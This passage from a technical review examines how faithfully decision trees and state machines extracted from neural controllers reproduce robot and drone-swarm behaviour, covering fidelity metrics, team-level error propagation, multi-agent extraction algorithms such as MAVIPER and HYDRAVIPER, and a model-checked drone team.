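Higher fidelity can also come with a lower return. In the LunarLander experiment described earlier, the tree agreed with its network more often than the logistic regression did but earned a far lower return. Qian and colleagues therefore use return as their main measure and fidelity as a secondary check, which suits a surrogate meant to replace the network but not one meant to explain it.

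Overall fidelity is an average, so frequent situations can hide errors in rare ones. Suppose a drone controller's surrogate is tested on 100,000 decisions, of which 1 percent come from dense clusters. Surrogate A is wrong in half of those 1,000 decisions and right everywhere else. Surrogate B is wrong in 1 percent of decisions everywhere. An error has a penalty of 0.2 in open space and 10 in a cluster, where it can cause a collision. Surrogate A has the higher fidelity, 99.5 percent against 99 percent, but its total penalty is 5,000, against 298 for Surrogate B.

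| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in open space | 0 of 99,000 | 990 of 99,000 |
| Errors in clusters | 500 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Fidelity on all test decisions | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Fidelity in clusters | 50% | 99% |
| Average cost per decision | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Fidelity if 30 percent of decisions come from clusters | 85% | 99% |

Surrogate A has higher overall fidelity, but it is wrong half the time in the clusters. The last row applies the same error rates to a more crowded flight. A's fidelity falls by more than 14 points there, although the surrogate has not changed.

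Bastani and colleagues call a state critical if one wrong action there forfeits all the remaining reward. They show that if the tree is accurate in critical states, the bound on the lost return grows only linearly with the horizon H. States where robots cluster together can be critical, and errors may also be concentrated there. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* reports that, in a simulated drone team, 68 percent of the disagreements between the tree and the original policy occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours within communication range.

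### The Breakout restart

In 2018, a state machine extracted from a network that played the Atari game Breakout scored almost half as many points fewer than the network because of a single rare situation. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. After clearing the first board, the player must press the fire button to continue. The recurrent network that Koul and colleagues trained scored 773 points, but the machine they extracted from it did not press the button and waited until the game timed out.

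Four versions with different code sizes scored 423, 415, 379 and 377 points. One full board is worth 432 points in this version of the game, so a player who never restarts cannot score more than that.

Minimisation did not cause the fault, since the best version scored 423 both before and after it. Koul and colleagues attribute the fault to the autoencoders, which copy rare moments poorly. An autoencoder learns by reducing its average error over the recordings, and a moment that lasts only a few frames has little effect on that average.

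To vary the recordings, they had the network play normally for a random number of steps in each one and from then on take a random action 30 percent of the time. But so many random moves probably make it harder to clear a board, so the recordings may have contained few restarts. Fine-tuning on the network's own games raised the scores but did not teach the machine to restart.

Koul and colleagues do not report how often the machine and the network agreed, so this example uses invented numbers to compare the measures. Suppose the network's game lasts 2,000 decisions, one of them is the restart, and the machine is wrong only there. Fidelity on the network's states is then 99.95 percent. When the machine plays, it clears the board after 1,000 decisions and then waits for another 1,000, at each of which the network would press fire. Fidelity on the machine's states is therefore 50 percent. A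 cost-weighted measure would also reveal the fault if the test data contained at least one restart.

### Outside the tested states

Measures based on samples cannot detect errors in situations that are missing from the test data. In an early demonstration with language models, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small models to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2024, first released in December 2023).

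Friedman and colleagues then simplified the part of the model that picks which earlier bracket to match. One method kept only the few directions in which the model's internal numbers vary most. Another replaced each set of numbers with the nearest cluster centre, much as researchers did in the 1990s to turn recurrent networks into state machines.

The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data, even with as few as four directions. On new patterns, it often differed from the original, which was still almost perfect, so anyone who judged the original by its simplified version would have underestimated it.

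A third simplification would have had the opposite effect, making the original model look more reliable than it was. The simplified model attended only to its highest-scoring earlier bracket. It matched the original except on brackets nested deeper than in training, where the original got about 75 percent right and the simplified model did slightly better.

Simplified versions of larger models trained to complete Java code also matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest for predictions that require precise copying. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one component that helps the model repeat an earlier name, agreement was 75 percent on Java and as low as 61 percent on another language. They found no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar inputs do not always cause one.

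These were small models, simplified one part at a time, and none of them controlled a robot, but the reason for the gap could still apply to extracted controllers. A method that fits a simple model to data keeps whatever explains most of that data, so it may drop a feature that is weak there and matters only in unfamiliar situations. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar examples in the fitting data might narrow the gap in some cases.

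Measuring faithfulness remains an open problem, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the proxy fidelity problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on how neural networks work internally. Two models can produce the same output by different internal steps, so a simplified model may add mechanisms or omit some of the original's. Finding no mechanism for deception in the simplified model therefore does not show that the original has none.

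Fidelity tests compare only the actions of the tree and the network, and only in the tested situations. A tree with no branch for ramming a neighbour therefore does not show that the network would never make the robot ram one.

Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions as one remedy. Researchers copy an internal value from one run into another, in both models, and check whether the outputs change in the same way. For an extracted state machine, they could copy the network's hidden state from a moment when the machine was in state B into a run where the machine was in state A. If the machine describes the network's memory correctly, the network should then behave as the machine does in state B. Barez and colleagues also propose looking for a mathematical limit on how far two models' internal computations can differ when their outputs are close. Such a limit would have to hold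 outside the tested inputs to be useful for safety.

### What a fidelity report should state

A single percentage is not enough to judge an extracted controller. A useful report gives at least four things:

1. **The states tested.** Dmitruka and Freivalds collected training examples only when at least one power line was above 85 percent of its rated load. Agreement on such states is a different quantity from agreement over a whole run. The report should also say whether the comparison uses the network's most likely action or one drawn at random. If the network chooses between two actions with odds of 60 to 40, even a perfect copy of its preferences matches a random draw only 60 percent of the time.
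2. **Who generated them.** The states may come from the network, the surrogate, a mixture of both, a grid or runs with random actions. For a team, the report should give the number of robots and say which controller each of them ran.
3. **The error by region.** Engineers should choose the regions before the test, for example by number of neighbours or distance to the nearest one. For each region, they should give the share of decisions, the fidelity, the fidelity of always choosing the most common action, and the cost of the errors.
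4. **The sample size.** Each region needs its own count, in decisions and in separate episodes. Twenty robots stuck in one cluster for 50 steps produce 1,000 decisions, but all of them come from a single jam.

Training and test data also need to be separated carefully. For a car-racing game, Dahlin and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the frames from the network's laps for testing. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so most test frames had near-copies in the training data. Setting aside whole laps, or a whole track, would have been a harder test.

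Faithfulness should also be measured on the model that people will use. Qian and colleagues measured fidelity and return on their full trees but cut the printed versions to depth three to make them readable, so the figures do not apply to the printed trees.

In the cluster example, a test of 100,000 decisions gives an estimate of 50 percent for surrogate A's fidelity in clusters, plus or minus about 3 points if the decisions are independent. A test of 1,000 decisions would contain only about ten from clusters, and five errors among those ten are compatible with a true fidelity anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. Even with no errors in 1,000 independent cluster decisions, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent.

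## Does an extracted model stay faithful when every robot in a team runs it?

It may not, even if each robot's tree or state machine copies its network almost perfectly. Engineers usually test an extracted model on recordings of a team in which every robot runs the original network. When every robot runs the extracted model instead, each robot's neighbours behave differently too, so the team can reach situations that never occurred in the recordings.

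### From one replaced robot to fifty

Suppose the wheeled robots' network turns right when a neighbour comes within 0.5 m, but the extracted tree does so only within 0.45 m. If one robot runs the tree and the rest run the network, that robot lets its neighbours come slightly closer. Most of them still turn away at 0.5 m, so gaps between 0.45 and 0.5 m stay rare.

If every robot runs the tree, none turns away until another is 0.45 m away, so a crowd settles at about that spacing instead of the network's 0.5 m. Each robot then occupies (0.45/0.5)² = 81 percent as much floor area, which makes the crowd about 23 percent denser. Gaps between 0.45 and 0.5 m, where the tree and the network disagree, become common.

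Extraction can also remove randomness that a team needs. Some networks draw each action at random with learned probabilities, whereas an ordinary decision tree always gives the same action for the same sensor reading. Liu and colleagues found that their robots jammed without random headings. A team running such trees could likewise get stuck where the network's occasional random moves would have freed it.

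Even a small error rate adds up across a team. If each robot's tree agrees with its network in 99 percent of decisions, and the errors of 50 robots are independent, all 50 agree with their networks at only about 60 percent of steps (0.99⁵⁰). For the whole team to agree at 99 percent of steps, each tree would need to agree with its network in about 99.98 percent of decisions.

Errors are probably not independent. The whole team would agree at only 50 percent of steps if no two of the 50 robots erred at the same step, and at 99 percent if all of them always erred together. In the simulated drone team mentioned earlier, most disagreements occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours, so errors may come in bursts. Bursts would leave more steps free of errors than independent errors would, but several robots in the same crowd would go wrong at once.

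Per-robot fidelity doesn't show how the team behaves when every robot runs an extracted model. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, for example, measures the fidelity of each drone's tree on 20,000 recorded decisions held out from training, so each result covers only one drone's choices in recorded situations.

### When errors spread

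The most dangerous errors in a team are those that make other robots more likely to get into trouble. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a very simple example. A mean-field game models a crowd so large that no single member noticeably affects it, so only the share of the crowd in each state matters.

In their game, every agent starts in a good state and can either stay there or move to a bad state. An agent in the bad state loses 1 point per step and can never leave. Staying in the good state is safe while the bad state is empty. Otherwise, an agent that tries to stay may fall into the bad state, with a probability that grows with the share of agents already there. A jam that catches more robots as it grows would work similarly.

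The expert always stays, so a crowd of experts never loses a point. Suppose an imitator moves by mistake in 1 percent of its decisions, and the probability of falling into the bad state equals the share of the crowd in that state. A single imitator among experts is still in the good state after n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ.

Suppose every agent is an imitator, and let g be the share of agents in the good state. An agent stays there only if it makes no mistake (probability 0.99) and does not otherwise fall into the bad state (probability g). The share after the next step is therefore 0.99 × g². If all agents start in the good state, the share after n steps is 0.99 to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

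| Steps | One imitator among experts: chance of being in the bad state | Everyone an imitator: share in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 26.8% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | more than 99.9% |

The imitator has 99 percent fidelity in both columns. The loss in the second column comes from the crowd, where each robot's mistake also puts the others at risk.

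Ramponi and colleagues also proved a general bound. It concerns exploitability, which is how much one agent could gain by switching to its best policy while everyone else keeps running the imitator. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and do not depend on the crowd, the bound for an imitator trained by behaviour cloning is

exploitability ≤ (H² + 2(1 + L)ᴴ / L²) × ε.

Here L measures how strongly the crowd affects each agent's movements, and ε is the imitation error on the experts' states, which is 0.02 if 1 percent of actions are wrong. If the crowd has no effect on movement, a different theorem gives H²ε, as for a single robot. With H = 20 and L = 0.5, the factor in front of ε is about 27,000 instead of 400. An error of 0.02 then gives a bound of 540, which guarantees nothing because no agent could gain more than 40.

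*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) compares replacing one expert with an imitator to replacing all of them, in crowds where random disturbances hit everyone at once, as a gust of wind might hit a whole drone swarm. The return of a single imitator among experts differs from the expert's by at most H²ε times the largest reward, however abruptly the crowd affects movement. When the whole population imitates, the paper's bound on exploitability grows exponentially with H.

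These results show what can go wrong, but they don't predict how a real team will perform. Both bounds are upper limits, and Ramponi and colleagues do not know whether the exponential growth is unavoidable. A real team is also finite and usually shares one reward, so its return matters more than its exploitability. In the two-state game, however, a small error can ruin the whole crowd's performance within ten steps.

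The theory also supports measuring error by comparing how often each combination of state and action occurs when every agent runs the imitator with how often it occurs when every agent runs the expert. With this measure, the bound grows only with H². The bound stays exponential if only one agent runs the imitator during the comparison while the others run the expert.

### How a team shifts between collective states

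Small changes in a robot's rule can also push a team from one collective state into another. *Indirect Swarm Control* (Vega, Mattson and colleagues, 2023) studied robots that drive at constant speed and have a binary sensor. A robot turns one way if it sees another robot in a cone ahead of it and the other way if it doesn't.

This one rule produced six group behaviours in simulation: a rotating circle called a mill, a pulsing circle, an ellipse, a circle that keeps collapsing and re-forming, disordered movement, and splitting into separate groups. Which one appears depends on the number of robots, their speed and turning rate, the range and angle of the sensor, and the starting positions.

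Vega and colleagues drew phase diagrams, which map the group's behaviour at each combination of two parameters. On the map of sensor angle against number of robots, the mill occupies only a thin band. They also showed that a perfect mill can last only if the robots turn tightly enough for the range of their sensors and the sensor's angle is 360 degrees divided by the number of robots, so ten robots need an angle of 36 degrees and twelve need 30.

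The cutoffs in an extracted tree act much like these parameters. A slightly wrong cutoff probably changes little if the team operates well inside one region of its phase diagram, but near a border it could change what the whole team does.

Abrupt changes also occur in physical robots. In *Programming Active Cohesive Granular Matter with Mechanically Induced Phase Changes* (2020), researchers fitted 30 simple robots with magnets of different strengths. As the magnets got stronger, the size of the largest cluster rose abruptly and then levelled off. Density can have a similar effect. *Effect of Swarm Density on Collective Tracking Performance* (2023) identifies a transition phase between low and high density, and recommends that designers find out which phase their swarm operates in before choosing its size.

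Some controllers do not always produce the same collective outcome. *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026) describes learned policies that were frozen after training and run from 8,000 random starting arrangements. With each of four separately trained policies, some runs ended with the agents dispersed and others with the agents gathered. Larger groups gathered more reliably, and the share of runs that ended in a gathering rose sharply over a narrow interval of visual range.

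Comparing a single run of each team is therefore unreliable, because a team running even an exact copy of such a policy could disperse in one run while the original team gathers in another. A better comparison uses the share of runs that end in each state. An approximate copy may change that share considerably if the visual range lies in the narrow interval where the outcome is uncertain.

### One tree at a time or all trees together

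*MAVIPER* (2022) introduced the first methods for extracting decision trees from several interacting networks. Its two algorithms, IVIPER and MAVIPER, both extend the single-robot method VIPER. They differ mainly in who controls the team while the algorithm collects training data.

| | IVIPER | MAVIPER |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers during data collection | One agent runs its latest tree, and the others run their networks | All agents run their latest trees |
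| Weight of a situation for an agent | The loss from its worst action if the others act as their networks would | The same loss, averaged over the actions that the others could take |
| Growth of the trees | Each tree grows on its own | The trees take turns to grow by one level |
| Final choice | The best tree for each agent, tested among networks | The best complete set of trees |

IVIPER treats the other agents as part of the environment. This works if only one agent will run a tree, or if the agents do not need to coordinate. If all of them will run trees, each tree has trained with better partners than it will actually have.

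MAVIPER grows the trees of a team together, as follows:

1. It takes one agent and goes through the rows of that agent's training data.
2. For each row, it predicts whether each agent's finished tree would choose the same action as its network. The trees are still incomplete, so it trains a temporary tree on the data at the relevant node and uses that tree's answer.
3. It discards the row if too few of the trees would be right. In the experiments, at most one tree in the team could be wrong.
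4. It adds one level to the agent's tree using the remaining rows, then moves on to the next agent.

Step 3 is used because one agent's correct action achieves little if its partners all act wrongly. Each tree has only a few tests, and this rule reserves them for situations that the team can handle together. A possible drawback for robots in a crowd is that the discarded rows are those in which several trees fail at once, so the trees get less training in the situations where errors come in bursts.

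Two ratios measure the results. The individual performance ratio is the team's performance when one agent runs its tree and everyone else runs a network, divided by the team's performance when all agents run networks. The joint performance ratio is the same, except that the whole team runs trees. Any opponents run networks in both cases.

The experiments used three simulated tasks on a flat surface, with 25 steps per episode. In physical deception, two defenders try to cover two targets so that an adversary cannot tell which one is real. In cooperative navigation, three agents spread out over three targets without colliding. In predator-prey, two slower predators chase two faster prey.

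With trees of depth 6, MAVIPER's individual ratio was above 0.75 in all three tasks, and so was IVIPER's except for the adversary in physical deception. The two methods differed more when whole teams ran trees. In cooperative navigation, all the methods did about equally well when a tree replaced one agent, but MAVIPER was significantly better than the others at every tree depth when trees replaced all three.

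The next table gives results for teams in which every member ran a tree of depth 4 against opponents that ran networks.

| Team running trees | Networks | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders: share of episodes in which they cover both targets | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Predators: collisions with prey per episode (higher is better) | 2.54 | 1.37 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
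| Prey: collisions with predators per episode (lower is better) | 2.54 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 5.82 |

The two defenders have to split up to cover both targets. In the MAVIPER trees, each defender's tests depended mainly on the position of a different target. In the IVIPER trees, both defenders' tests depended mainly on the real target, so the pair was unlikely to split up. Each IVIPER tree may have worked reasonably well with a network, which could cover whichever target was left, but the two trees worked poorly together.

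MAVIPER's advantage was smaller in predator-prey, where it was significantly better than IVIPER in only two of the settings tested, for prey at depth 2 and for predators at depth 4. Even MAVIPER's predators caught the neural prey only about half as often as the neural predators did.

Which method looks best also depends on the score used. When the researchers replaced one defender and measured reward instead of success rate, behaviour cloning did best at depth 6. The defenders' reward depends partly on how well the adversary does, so a weak defender can earn a good reward against a weak adversary.

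*MAVIPER* compares performance but does not report how often the trees and networks choose the same action, so even a joint ratio near 1 would not show high fidelity. The teams had only two or three members, so the experiments provide little evidence about a swarm of 50, where jams and clusters become possible.

### Larger teams and a bound on the loss

MAVIPER is slow because it trains many temporary trees. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) replaces MAVIPER's joint tree growth with a simpler algorithm called HYDRAVIPER, in which all members of a team learn from one shared set of situations and each tree then grows separately.

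HYDRAVIPER chooses these situations using the networks' estimates of future reward, averaged over the team. It weights each situation by how much lower this average is when the team takes the worst possible combination of actions than when it acts as its networks would. The shared data therefore concentrates on moments when the team's joint choice matters. The algorithm discards situations with almost no weight and collects new ones with the latest trees. At the end, it tests the candidate sets of trees and gives more test runs to the promising ones.

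Chen, Milani and colleagues tested it on two of the earlier tasks and on simulated traffic lights, where each agent controls one intersection. All trees had a depth of 4.

| Task | Agents replaced | Networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty (lower is better) | 3 | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Physical deception, defenders' reward (higher is better) | 2 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
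| Cologne traffic, queue length (lower is better) | 3 | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Ingolstadt traffic, queue length (lower is better) | 7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER on the first two tasks and did better on the traffic tasks. It also trained faster, taking about 20 minutes instead of more than three hours on physical deception. In Ingolstadt, its trees produced clearly shorter queues than the networks did. The trees could therefore be useful to a city that wants to replace the networks, but they behave too differently to explain them.

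HYDRAVIPER needs the networks' estimates of future reward for every combination of the agents' observations and actions, which many training methods do not produce. It must also go through every combination of actions within a team. A team of 50 drones with five possible actions each would have about 9 × 10³⁴ combinations.

The remedy is to divide the agents into smaller groups, assuming that distant agents hardly influence each other. Splitting the seven Ingolstadt intersections into two groups of neighbours cut the largest number of combinations from 1,944 to 72 without lowering performance. But unlike traffic lights, drones change neighbours as they fly, so a fixed grouping could soon be out of date.

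Grouping also brings back part of the original problem, because HYDRAVIPER does not test how the trees of neighbouring groups behave together when it chooses the final trees. It collects its training data with all the trees running, but it chooses each group's final trees while the other groups run their networks.

None of these algorithms limits how much return a team can lose. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, derived such a bound for teams with a shared reward, along with an extraction method based on it. For n agents whose trees have L leaves each, the loss in return compared with the original policy is at most

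a constant × √(ε / (log₂(L + 1) − 1)) × n × Q,

where Q is the size of the largest set of estimated future rewards for any observation. The term ε measures how badly the leaves mix different situations. For each observation, the method lists the estimated future reward of every action. Two observations belong in the same leaf if their lists point in nearly the same direction, because the same action is then likely to suit both. ε is the average deviation from this ideal.

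The RGMDT proof replaces the agents' policies with trees one at a time and adds up the losses, so its bound grows linearly with the number of agents. The mean-field bound grows exponentially, but the two are not directly comparable. The mean-field bound measures error on the experts' own states, while the ε in the RGMDT bound weights the observations within a leaf by how often they occur when the trees are in control. This means ε already includes the effect of a tree team drifting into unfamiliar crowds, and it can't be calculated from recordings of the original team.

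The bound also assumes that the observations and actions form finite lists, the trees are perfectly balanced, and the future rewards are known. The original policy in the theorem can use all agents' observations, whereas each tree normally uses only its own agent's. Chen, Mei and colleagues do not give the constant, so nobody can calculate a guaranteed loss for a particular team. Even if the constant were 1, ε would have to be below 0.0028 to bring the bound under Q itself for a team of 50 robots with 255 leaves each.

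RGMDT, the extraction method, grows the agents' trees in turn, each time recalculating the estimated rewards to account for the other agents' current trees. Chen, Mei and colleagues tested this in a maze where two or three agents chase a target. With three agents and four leaves per tree, RGMDT completed the task, but MAVIPER and the other methods did not. When the trees did not take turns growing, the average reward fell from 42.0 to 16.3 and the agents failed the task. The tests support coordinated growth, but again only for very small teams.

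### Five behaviours from a swarm of aircraft

In an older study of a larger team, *Reverse-engineering of Artificially Evolved Controllers for Swarms of Robots*, Hauert, Zufferey and Floreano (2009) worked out a network's rules by hand. They simulated 20 small fixed-wing aircraft that had no positioning system and had to form a wireless link between a base and a person on the ground. Each aircraft ran a copy of the same small network, which an evolutionary algorithm had designed by repeatedly keeping and varying the best candidates.

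The network had four hidden units and three inputs: the aircraft's compass heading, the number of relays between the aircraft and the base, and the number of relays between the aircraft and the person. Its output was a turning rate. The aircraft formed a chain that grew northward from the base, swept from west to east until it found the person, and then held the link.

From the flight paths, Hauert and colleagues identified five behaviours that account for this:

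- Each aircraft always turns in the same direction and varies how sharply it turns, so that its circles drift in a chosen direction.
- An aircraft with a connection to the base drifts north, away from it.
- An aircraft that has lost the base drifts back toward it.
- The average turning rate with a connection to the base is different from the rate without one.
- An aircraft connected to both the base and the person circles on the spot as tightly as it can.

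This list does not include the sweep, which arises because the aircraft at the end of the chain keep losing and regaining their connection. Their average turning rate changes each time, so they return along a slightly different path, and the whole chain moves sideways.

Hauert and colleagues then wrote a simpler controller, equivalent to a decision tree with three leaves. An aircraft circles tightly if it has both connections, drifts north if it has only the base connection, and drifts south otherwise. The evolved network also varied the flight path slightly with the number of relays between an aircraft and the base. Aircraft near the base therefore moved sideways more slowly, and the chain swung around the base like the hand of a clock. The new controller leaves out this variation, so the aircraft in its chain move sideways in parallel.

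The researchers wanted this change because they were planning for a base made of radio beacons along a road. Even so, a small simplification in each aircraft altered the motion of the swarm. An explanation of the evolved network that made the same simplification would have predicted the wrong sweep.

Small changes in the numbers also had large effects. Each drift depends on two turning radii, one for flying toward the chosen direction and one for flying away from it. To search an area 500 m deep and 500 m wide, the best radii were 16 and 25 m with a connection to the base and 23 and 25 m without one. Changes of at most 3 m, to 14 and 22 m with a connection and 23 and 24 m without one, adapted the search to an area 750 m wide.

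In 100 simulated trials with a 500 m square, the new swarm found every person and kept the link until the end, with interruptions. The median chance that a data packet got through was 81 percent. Hauert and colleagues do not report how often the new controller and the network would choose the same turning rate, and they flew the new controller in a different scenario. Its results therefore measure how useful it is rather than how closely it matches the network.

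### From swarm motion back to rules

Hauert later worked on the reverse problem of finding the rules from the motion alone. *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors* (Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert, 2022) derives a behaviour tree from the path of every robot, without access to the controller or its sensors. The tree here is a list of three actions that a robot carries out in order at each step. There were nine possible actions, such as moving toward neighbours, avoiding collisions, moving at random or heading north-east.

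The method compares swarms by eight measurements, including the position of the swarm's centre, its radius, the average distance to the nearest neighbour, and how well the robots are connected. An evolutionary algorithm starts with 50 random trees, simulates a swarm of 20 robots with each one, and keeps the trees whose swarms come closest to the observed swarm on these measurements. It then varies those trees and repeats the process for 30 generations.

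Alharthi and colleagues tested the method on swarms that ran 100 randomly generated behaviour trees. It recovered 75 of them exactly, and the other 25 results each shared at least one action with the original tree. It found fewer exact matches with longer lists of actions: 70 out of 100 with four actions, 57 with five and 43 with six.

The method failed to recover the random-movement action in 22 of 37 cases, and in 18 of these it chose collision avoidance instead. If a tree combines collision avoidance with an action that draws robots together, the robots alternately push apart and pull together, which can look like random motion. Choosing three actions from a list of nine gives only 165 combinations if order does not matter, and the algorithm simulates about 1,500 trees per search. The misses therefore probably occurred because different trees produce similar measurements, not because the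 search was too short.

A rule extracted from a swarm's collective behaviour may reproduce that behaviour without being the rule the robots use, because two swarms can move alike while their robots follow different rules. The difference may appear only in a new situation, such as a larger swarm.

The experiment was also easier than extracting a model from a neural network would be, because every original was a behaviour tree built from the same nine actions. An exact match was therefore always possible. A neural controller may do something that no combination of the nine actions can reproduce.

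### When two collective behaviours count as the same

To test whether a surrogate team behaves like the original team, engineers need a measure of similarity between swarms. Jesus and Kuckling (2026), in *How Swarms Differ*, found that common measures can give absurd results. They simulated six behaviours with 30 or 40 agents: two kinds of flocking, gathering, spreading out, and two kinds of random walk. They compared every pair using four sets of measurements from earlier research and four ways of turning them into a score.

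One comparison applied cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, to the eight measurements from Alharthi and colleagues. Gathering and spreading out scored 0.86, although they are opposites, while the two kinds of flocking scored only 0.83.

The same eight measurements worked much better with a different score, which sorts each measurement into low, medium or high and counts how often the swarm is in each combination. This score clearly separated flocking from gathering. But when Jesus and Kuckling applied it to the agents' positions and velocities, gathering and spreading out again scored as more alike than the two kinds of flocking. They conclude that the score depends on the choice of measure at least as much as on the behaviours.

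The best of the programs trained to recognise the six behaviours was right in 49 percent of test cases, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing, even though its input included the agents' exact positions and velocities. Each test case lasted only half a second of simulated time, which probably made the task harder.

Names for collective states have a similar weakness. Vega and colleagues call a group a mill if the robots' distances from the centre are nearly equal, and they chose the cutoff between a mill and an ellipse by eye. Two teams that look almost the same can get different names if they fall on either side of that cutoff.

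A general similarity score is therefore a poor test of a surrogate. Engineers can instead measure quantities that matter for the task, such as the smallest distance between two robots, the size of the largest cluster or the share of runs that end in a jam. They also need to know how much the original team varies from run to run, so that they can tell a fault in the surrogate from chance.

Suppose a team of 50 robots running the original neural controller jams in 12 of 200 simulated runs, then in 15 of another 200. Chance can explain that difference. If a team of 50 robots running the extracted tree then jams in 31 of 200 runs, the jam rate has risen from about 7 percent to 15.5 percent, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce. Engineers can then repeat the test with the tree running on 1, 10 and 25 of the robots to see how many it takes before jams become more frequent.

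## What did the verification of a simulated drone team through decision trees show?

The verification showed that engineers can replace every neural network in a small drone team with a decision tree, translate the trees into a probabilistic model, and use a model checker to estimate how often the drones would collide. For five drones, the model checker estimated collisions in 0.3 percent of flights, compared with 0.2 percent in simulated flights with the original networks. Both figures apply to a simple grid world and don't prove that the neural team is safe. Some of the other published numbers contradict each other.

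The study is *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* by Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal, which the robotics conference IROS accepted for 2026.

### The drones and their messages

Three, five or seven identical drones fly over a grid of 20 by 20 cells and try to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves up, down, left or right. A flight ends after 200 steps or when the team has captured all the targets. The team earns 10 points per target and 100 more for capturing all three. It loses 1 point per collision and 0.01 per step.

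Each drone observes 14 numbers, including its position, its velocity and how many neighbours it has. It can sense a target only within two cells, so it also relies on messages. At every step it sends one of 128 symbols, which have no preset meanings, to the drones within 8 cells. To choose a symbol, the drone's network turns the observation into a vector, finds the closest entry in a learned table, and sends that entry's index.

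In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) had already tested a similar scheme with 16 symbols in a search-and-rescue grid. Teams of four succeeded in 38.8 percent of episodes with messages and 13.8 percent without. Some symbols mostly signaled targets, and others obstacles. Success fell from 45.2 percent with two drones to 31.8 percent with eight, even with a new policy trained for each team size.

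### From networks to trees

The first of the study's four stages prepares the trees' inputs. Trees fitted to the 14 raw numbers matched their networks in only 78.2 percent of decisions, so Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 new inputs. Fifteen are spatial, such as the distance to the nearest target or to the edge of the grid. Twenty describe communication, such as the symbols received and the number of drones in range. The other 15 describe the task, such as the time left. Agreement with the networks rose to 89.4 percent with the spatial inputs, 94.7 percent with communication added, and 97.9 percent with all 50.

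Some of these inputs contain information that a drone lacks. The distance to the nearest target is the most common input, used in 18 percent of all tests in the trees. Farooq and Iqbal compute it from the true positions of the drones and targets, but a drone senses a target only within two cells. The trees can therefore replace the networks in a model, but a drone could not run its tree without knowing where the targets are.

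In the second stage, CART fits a separate tree for each drone to decisions recorded in 1,000 flights, without the joint training that MAVIPER uses. The trees for five drones have depth 15. Depth 10 gives a fidelity of 91.2 percent, and depth 20 gives 98.3 percent but makes verification 71 percent slower. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that human auditors read only the parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

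Fidelity is 98.2 percent with three drones, 97.9 with five and 96.8 with seven. The drop from five to seven drones is the largest, but the figures vary by 0.9 to 1.5 points, so part of the decline may be due to chance. Five drones that fly for all 200 steps make 1,000 decisions, so 97.9 percent fidelity means about 21 disagreements per flight.

The kind of message also affects fidelity. Farooq and Iqbal extracted trees from two other types of network, CommNet and TarMAC, whose messages are lists of continuous numbers. These teams succeeded about as often as the first one, but their trees reached only 84.7 and 86.3 percent fidelity and met 13 and 14 of the 18 properties tested, compared with 16 for the first team. The researchers had sorted the messages into 128 clusters to make the set of possible messages finite. This clustering probably did not cause the low fidelity, because trees fitted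 to the original numbers reached only 85.1 percent.

### From trees to a probabilistic model

The third stage translates the trees into a Markov chain, a list of states with a probability for each move between them. PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance, can then compute the probability that a property holds. COOL-MC builds such a chain without trees, by running the network on each state the system can reach to get its action. *Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Multi-Bridge Network Maintenance* (2026) applies it to a policy for maintaining bridges. Farooq and Iqbal write that they chose trees because tools of this kind handle only one agent.

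Every test in the model uses whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The two are equivalent on a grid, because squared distances there are whole numbers and 3.5² is 12.25.

The grid's rules are deterministic, so a drone always moves as commanded. The probabilities in the model come from random starting positions and from errors at the leaves of the trees. For example, if the network chose a leaf's action in 47 of the 50 held-out decisions that reached the leaf, the model takes that action with probability 0.94 and each of the other four with probability 0.015.

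PRISM therefore checks a tree that makes random errors. Real disagreements between the network and the tree are less random. If the network turns away from a certain kind of cluster and the tree flies on, the two differ every time that cluster forms, perhaps for many steps in a row. The leaf probabilities are also rough because they come from 20,000 held-out decisions over about 1,800 leaves, an average of 11 per leaf. Removing the random errors lowered the collision estimate from 0.3 to 0.25 percent and did not change which properties were met.

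A pair of drones could in principle be in about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ joint states, but Farooq and Iqbal report that it can reach only about 160,000. That number is hard to explain, because two drones on 400 cells already have 400 × 400 = 160,000 combinations of positions, and random starts make practically all of them reachable. The model is also supposed to track velocity, messages, captured targets and time, and differences in these should add more reachable states.

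### Checking the drones in pairs

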